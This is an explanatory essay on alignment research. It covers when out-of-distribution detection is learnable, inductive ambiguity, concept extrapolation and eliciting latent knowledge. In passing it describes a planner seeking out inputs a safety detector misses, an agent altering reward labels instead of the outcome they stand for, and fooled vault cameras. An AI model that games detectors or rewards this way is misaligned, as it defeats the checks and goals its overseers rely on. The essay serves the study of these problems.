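An agent might avoid many errors by recognizing inputs unlike its training data, a task called out-of-distribution detection. In *Is Out-of-Distribution Detection Learnable?*, Fang, Li and colleagues (2022) asked when a learner can acquire this ability from familiar inputs alone. In their setup, an unknown share α of test inputs is unfamiliar. The learner succeeds if, as it receives more data, its error approaches the lowest error any available rule could achieve. A single method must succeed for every pair of familiar and unfamiliar distributions under consideration.

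They prove that this is possible only if, for every value of α,

lowest total error = (1 − α) × lowest error on familiar inputs + α × lowest error on unfamiliar inputs

In other words, a single rule must be able to do as well as possible on both kinds of input. This usually fails when the two kinds overlap. Suppose that 20% of familiar inputs and 50% of unfamiliar ones look exactly alike, and that the learner can identify all the others. It must either accept or reject the lookalikes:

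| Share of unfamiliar inputs | Error if it accepts the lookalikes | Error if it rejects them |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 5% | 18% |
| 50% | 25% | 10% |

The learner should accept the lookalikes in the first case and reject them in the second. But it sees only familiar inputs during training, and these are the same in both cases, so it can't learn which rule to use, however much training data it gets. A robot whose camera can't distinguish a dry floor from an oily one has this problem. *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection* (Garov and Chaudhuri, 2025) notes that learning can be possible despite an overlap if the share of unfamiliar inputs is known in advance.

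Even without an overlap, detection can be impossible to learn. Fang and colleagues prove this for any set of rules that has a finite VC dimension (a measure of complexity), includes a rule to reject any given input, and includes rules that accept arbitrarily many inputs. A finite VC dimension is normally enough to make ordinary classification learnable, but it isn't enough here because unfamiliar inputs may lie in any gap between the training examples.

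For standard fully connected neural networks, they show that detection is learnable without an overlap exactly when the number of possible inputs is finite. Digital images meet this condition, but that helps little in practice because the number of possible images is so large. For colour images of 128 by 128 pixels, with 256 levels per colour channel, that number has more than 118,000 digits.

Detection can still be learned when unfamiliar images differ clearly from familiar ones in both content and style, but Fang and colleagues advise against expecting one method to work everywhere. *On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection* (Fang, Li and colleagues, 2024) extends the analysis to methods that only rank inputs by familiarity, without choosing a threshold. Similar impossibility theorems apply to these methods, so the difficulty isn't just in choosing the threshold.

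Garov and Chaudhuri look for conditions under which learning becomes possible. They distinguish a learner that needs at most a known amount of data from one that will eventually succeed but may need any amount, depending on the unknown distribution. They assume no overlap and do not restrict the rules the learner may use.

| Additional assumption | Will the learner eventually succeed? | Is there a known limit on the data it needs? |
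|---|---|---|
| None | No | No |
| A minimum distance between familiar and unfamiliar inputs | Yes | Yes, if the familiar inputs lie in an area of limited size |
| Familiar or unfamiliar inputs have a smoothly varying density | Yes | Yes, under the same condition |
| Familiar inputs fill a convex region | Not in two or more dimensions | No |
| Familiar inputs fill a convex region and have a density | Yes | No, even in an area of limited size |

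The result in the first row disproves a conjecture by Fang and colleagues. The second result uses a simple method. If unfamiliar inputs are always more than 0.1 away from familiar ones, the learner can accept everything within 0.1 of a training example and reject the rest. It never accepts an unfamiliar input, and it rejects fewer familiar ones as the examples fill the space. Five well-placed examples can cover a line of length 1, but covering a six-dimensional cube with sides of length 1 takes more than 190,000, even with ideal placement.

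This is the KWIK learner's approach, with the same weakness. If the real distance is 0.05 instead of 0.1, the learner can accept unfamiliar inputs with complete confidence.

Garov and Chaudhuri suggest that practical detectors may work well because real data have convenient properties and aren't the worst possible case. That explanation is reasonable for detectors that face ordinary inputs, but it is less reassuring when an agent uses a planner, because the planner searches for actions with high predicted returns and may find the rare inputs that the detector misses.

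### When the data fit more than one concept

An agent may predict every event correctly and still misjudge what its goal requires. An old fable in machine learning describes a neural network that seemed to have learned to detect tanks hidden in a forest. All the photographs with tanks came from sunny days, and all those without tanks came from cloudy days. The network had learned to tell bright pictures from dark ones. The training data left two combinations without a label:

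| | Sunny | Cloudy |
|---|---|---|
| Tank | Yes | No label |
| No tank | No label | No |

"Tank" and "sunny day" fit the labels equally well, so collecting more photographs of the same two kinds would not have helped. Alignment researchers call this an inductive ambiguity, meaning that more than one plausible concept fits the data. The network's world model isn't at fault, because even if it could predict every pixel of a photograph of a tank in the rain, those predictions wouldn't determine which label the designers would want.

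The agent could find its mistake by asking people about cases where the two concepts give different answers. If it has learned to detect brightness instead of tanks, it would help to ask about a picture of a tank on a cloudy day. But the agent may ask about pictures of medium brightness, to find the exact cut-off. If it invents these pictures, they may be meaningless patches of grey, which people would say contain no tanks. The agent would then conclude that only very bright pictures contain tanks. jessicat notes that, in general, learners that choose their own questions may ask strange ones instead of informative ones.

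The number of possible concepts grows very quickly with the number of features. With two features, the two empty cells allow four concepts: "tank", "sunny", "tank and sunny", and "tank or sunny". With five yes-or-no features that always occur together in training, 30 combinations have no label, and more than a billion concepts fit the data. Nobody can resolve all of these by asking, so the agent needs some idea of which concepts people are likely to have in mind.

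It can also act cautiously while the ambiguity remains. A conservative concept boundary surrounds the positive examples as tightly as possible, instead of including everything that isn't clearly negative. With this boundary, the network would answer "yes" only for a tank on a sunny day, the only combination that all four concepts include. This suits an agent that produces things, because its output will closely resemble the approved examples. It doesn't suit an alarm, which would miss every tank on a cloudy day. An alarm needs a narrow concept of "no tank", so that anything unusual sets it off. In general, the narrow concept should be the one that lets the agent proceed.

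### Concept extrapolation

A conservative boundary keeps an agent close to its examples, but a powerful agent may change the world so much that the examples no longer apply. In the AXRP podcast interview *Concept Extrapolation with Stuart Armstrong*, Armstrong describes model splintering, in which the concepts used to define a goal break down as the agent's model of the world changes. Concept extrapolation is the attempt to extend those concepts to the new situation.

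In one of Armstrong's examples, pictures of smiling people have the word "happy" written on them and pictures of other people have the word "sad". An agent that is rewarded for "happy" pictures has no reason to distinguish the word from the face until it learns to change the text. The word may then no longer match the face, and the agent has to decide which one it was being rewarded for. Armstrong and his colleagues published a benchmark in which a system has to generate several possible meanings when this happens.

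A network can use unlabelled data to identify which possible meanings of a label to consider. In another test, each labelled picture shows the same digit twice, one above the other, and the label is "zero" or "one". People see two features, the upper digit and the lower one, but a network could use any of hundreds, such as the upper left curve of one zero. If it is then given unlabelled pictures of a zero above a one, it can infer that the upper and lower digits vary separately and should be treated as rival meanings. If the pictures instead show digits whose left and right halves differ, other meanings become relevant.

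Some old concepts have one clear successor. Energy meant something slightly different before and after relativity, but physicists could see the continuity. Other concepts split, as the everyday idea of heat did when it led both to the physicist's definition of temperature and to the study of how warmth feels. Which successor matters depends on the purpose, so an agent facing such a split needs to know what people want the concept for.

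Armstrong is hopeful that a good world model will make the right extrapolation easier to find. If an agent learns from videos of happy people, the simplest explanation of its reward is that it should produce more such videos. But he believes that "make real people happy" would also be a fairly simple explanation for an agent that already knows people exist, and far more natural than one involving stock prices. He says no theory guarantees that concept extrapolation will work or that it will fail. His mathematical framework is so general that he can easily construct examples of both, so he regards the question as mainly experimental.

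### Can a safe concept extend itself without limit?

According to one argument, automatic concept extrapolation with a strict safety guarantee may be too ambitious. The argument starts from eliciting latent knowledge, a problem posed by the Alignment Research Center. In this problem, a model predicts what the cameras in a vault will show if a security system carries out a given plan. People want to know whether a diamond will still be in the vault, but the cameras could be fooled. A second program, the reporter, reads the model's internal calculations and answers the question directly.

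People can label only an "easy set" of cases, such as plans that use a single mechanism. The argument considers a method, called an automated ontology identifier, that produces reporters with two properties:

- The reporter never answers "yes" when the truth is "no", though it may answer "no" when the truth is "yes".
- It correctly answers "yes" in at least one case outside the easy set, provided that the predictive model has computed something useful for the question.

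Both requirements seem modest. Without the first, the reporter could answer at random, and without the second, it could memorize the labels. But together they allow the method to train on its own answers:

1. Train a predictive model and find a reporter from the labelled cases.
2. Every new "yes" is certain to be correct, so add those cases to the easy set.
3. Train another model on the larger set, perhaps with different sensors, and find another reporter.
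4. Answer "yes" whenever any of the reporters does. None of them gives a false "yes", so the combination doesn't either.

Suppose a suitable predictive model can always be found as long as some cases remain outside the easy set. Then the process can stop only when it answers every case correctly, so a small set of labels from ordinary situations would be enough to extend a concept to every situation under consideration, however strange.

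The proponents find this hard to believe, because extending a concept can involve a choice that depends on human values. In one of their examples, a paragliding event had separate rules for licensed and unlicensed pilots. When an experienced foreign pilot arrived without a local licence, the organizers had to decide what the distinction was for. In a more extreme example, a surgical robot turns a dog into its exact mirror image. Every organ is healthy, but the dog will starve because its body can't use any food on Earth. A mirrored diamond would be fine, and so would a dog that had only been turned around. To extend "healthy" correctly, a reporter needs information about which changes matter to the owner, but its labels came from factual questions about ordinary cases. It seems to need the same information to stop extending the concept at the right point.

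The proponents call this early work and say they have no formal impossibility result. They haven't shown that the repeated process approaches a final answer, some of their definitions are incomplete, and they accept that either part of the argument may be wrong. A proof would apply only to an automatic method with a safety guarantee and labels from a limited range of cases, so it wouldn't rule out understanding a neural network by studying it piece by piece.

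One of the critics' objections was that endless progress need not lead very far. Suppose a program can classify an essay as being about astrology or not if the essay has at most 100,000 characters. A trivial improvement is to delete a space from the end of a longer essay and try again. Repeating this improvement adds new cases forever, but the program still never can classify an essay over the limit that ends in a word. The proponents accepted that they might need a stronger requirement, such as solving a fixed share of the remaining cases in each round. At 10% per round, 22 rounds would solve 90% of them.

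Another objection is that no reporter can be completely certain. If each round has a 1% chance of adding a false "yes", only 37% of 100-round runs will be free of errors. The proponents suggested requiring several independently trained reporters to agree. If two reporters each had a 1% error rate and their errors were independent, both would be wrong only once in 10,000 cases. But critics replied that the errors might not be independent, even with different sensors. If both reporters make the same mistakes, the rate remains 1%, just as several networks can agree on a wrong prediction. A commenter proposed a simpler remedy, which the proponents welcomed. It was to treat the reporter's answers as less certain than the original labels, and to lower confidence as the answers get further from those labels.

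Several critics objected that repetition can't create information. If the labels don't determine the answer to a new case, retraining on answers derived from those labels won't determine it either. One critic described two possible worlds with the same easy set but different answers to some new case. A reporter that must never give a false "yes" has to answer "no" in both. The proponents replied that the same reasoning seemed to rule out ordinary learning, although people often learn a concept from a few examples. They added that the labels might contain more information than they appear to, and that the rounds of retraining could be a slow way of extracting it.

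This exchange resembles Yang and colleagues' result that a safe region can grow only if something connects tried actions to untried ones. People learn from a few examples because they already share many expectations about which concepts are natural. A reporter could do the same, but its guarantee would then depend on those expectations as well as on the labels. The argument leaves open whether such a reporter is possible, but it shows that assuming a useful predictive model at every stage is a very strong assumption, because it has to hold for the strangest cases as well as the next easy one.

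The most practical reply is that a reporter doesn't have to answer every question. The argument assumes that each case has a definite answer, so cases where the meaning of "diamond" or "healthy" is unclear should not have been in the set. A reporter could call those cases ambiguous, and a planner could choose a plan for which the answer is a clear "yes". If a surgeon's robot can cure the dog by an ordinary operation, nobody needs to decide whether a mirrored dog is healthy. The reporter would still have to recognize the mirrored dog as unclear, even though the owner, who has never heard of molecules with the wrong handedness, would probably have labelled it healthy.
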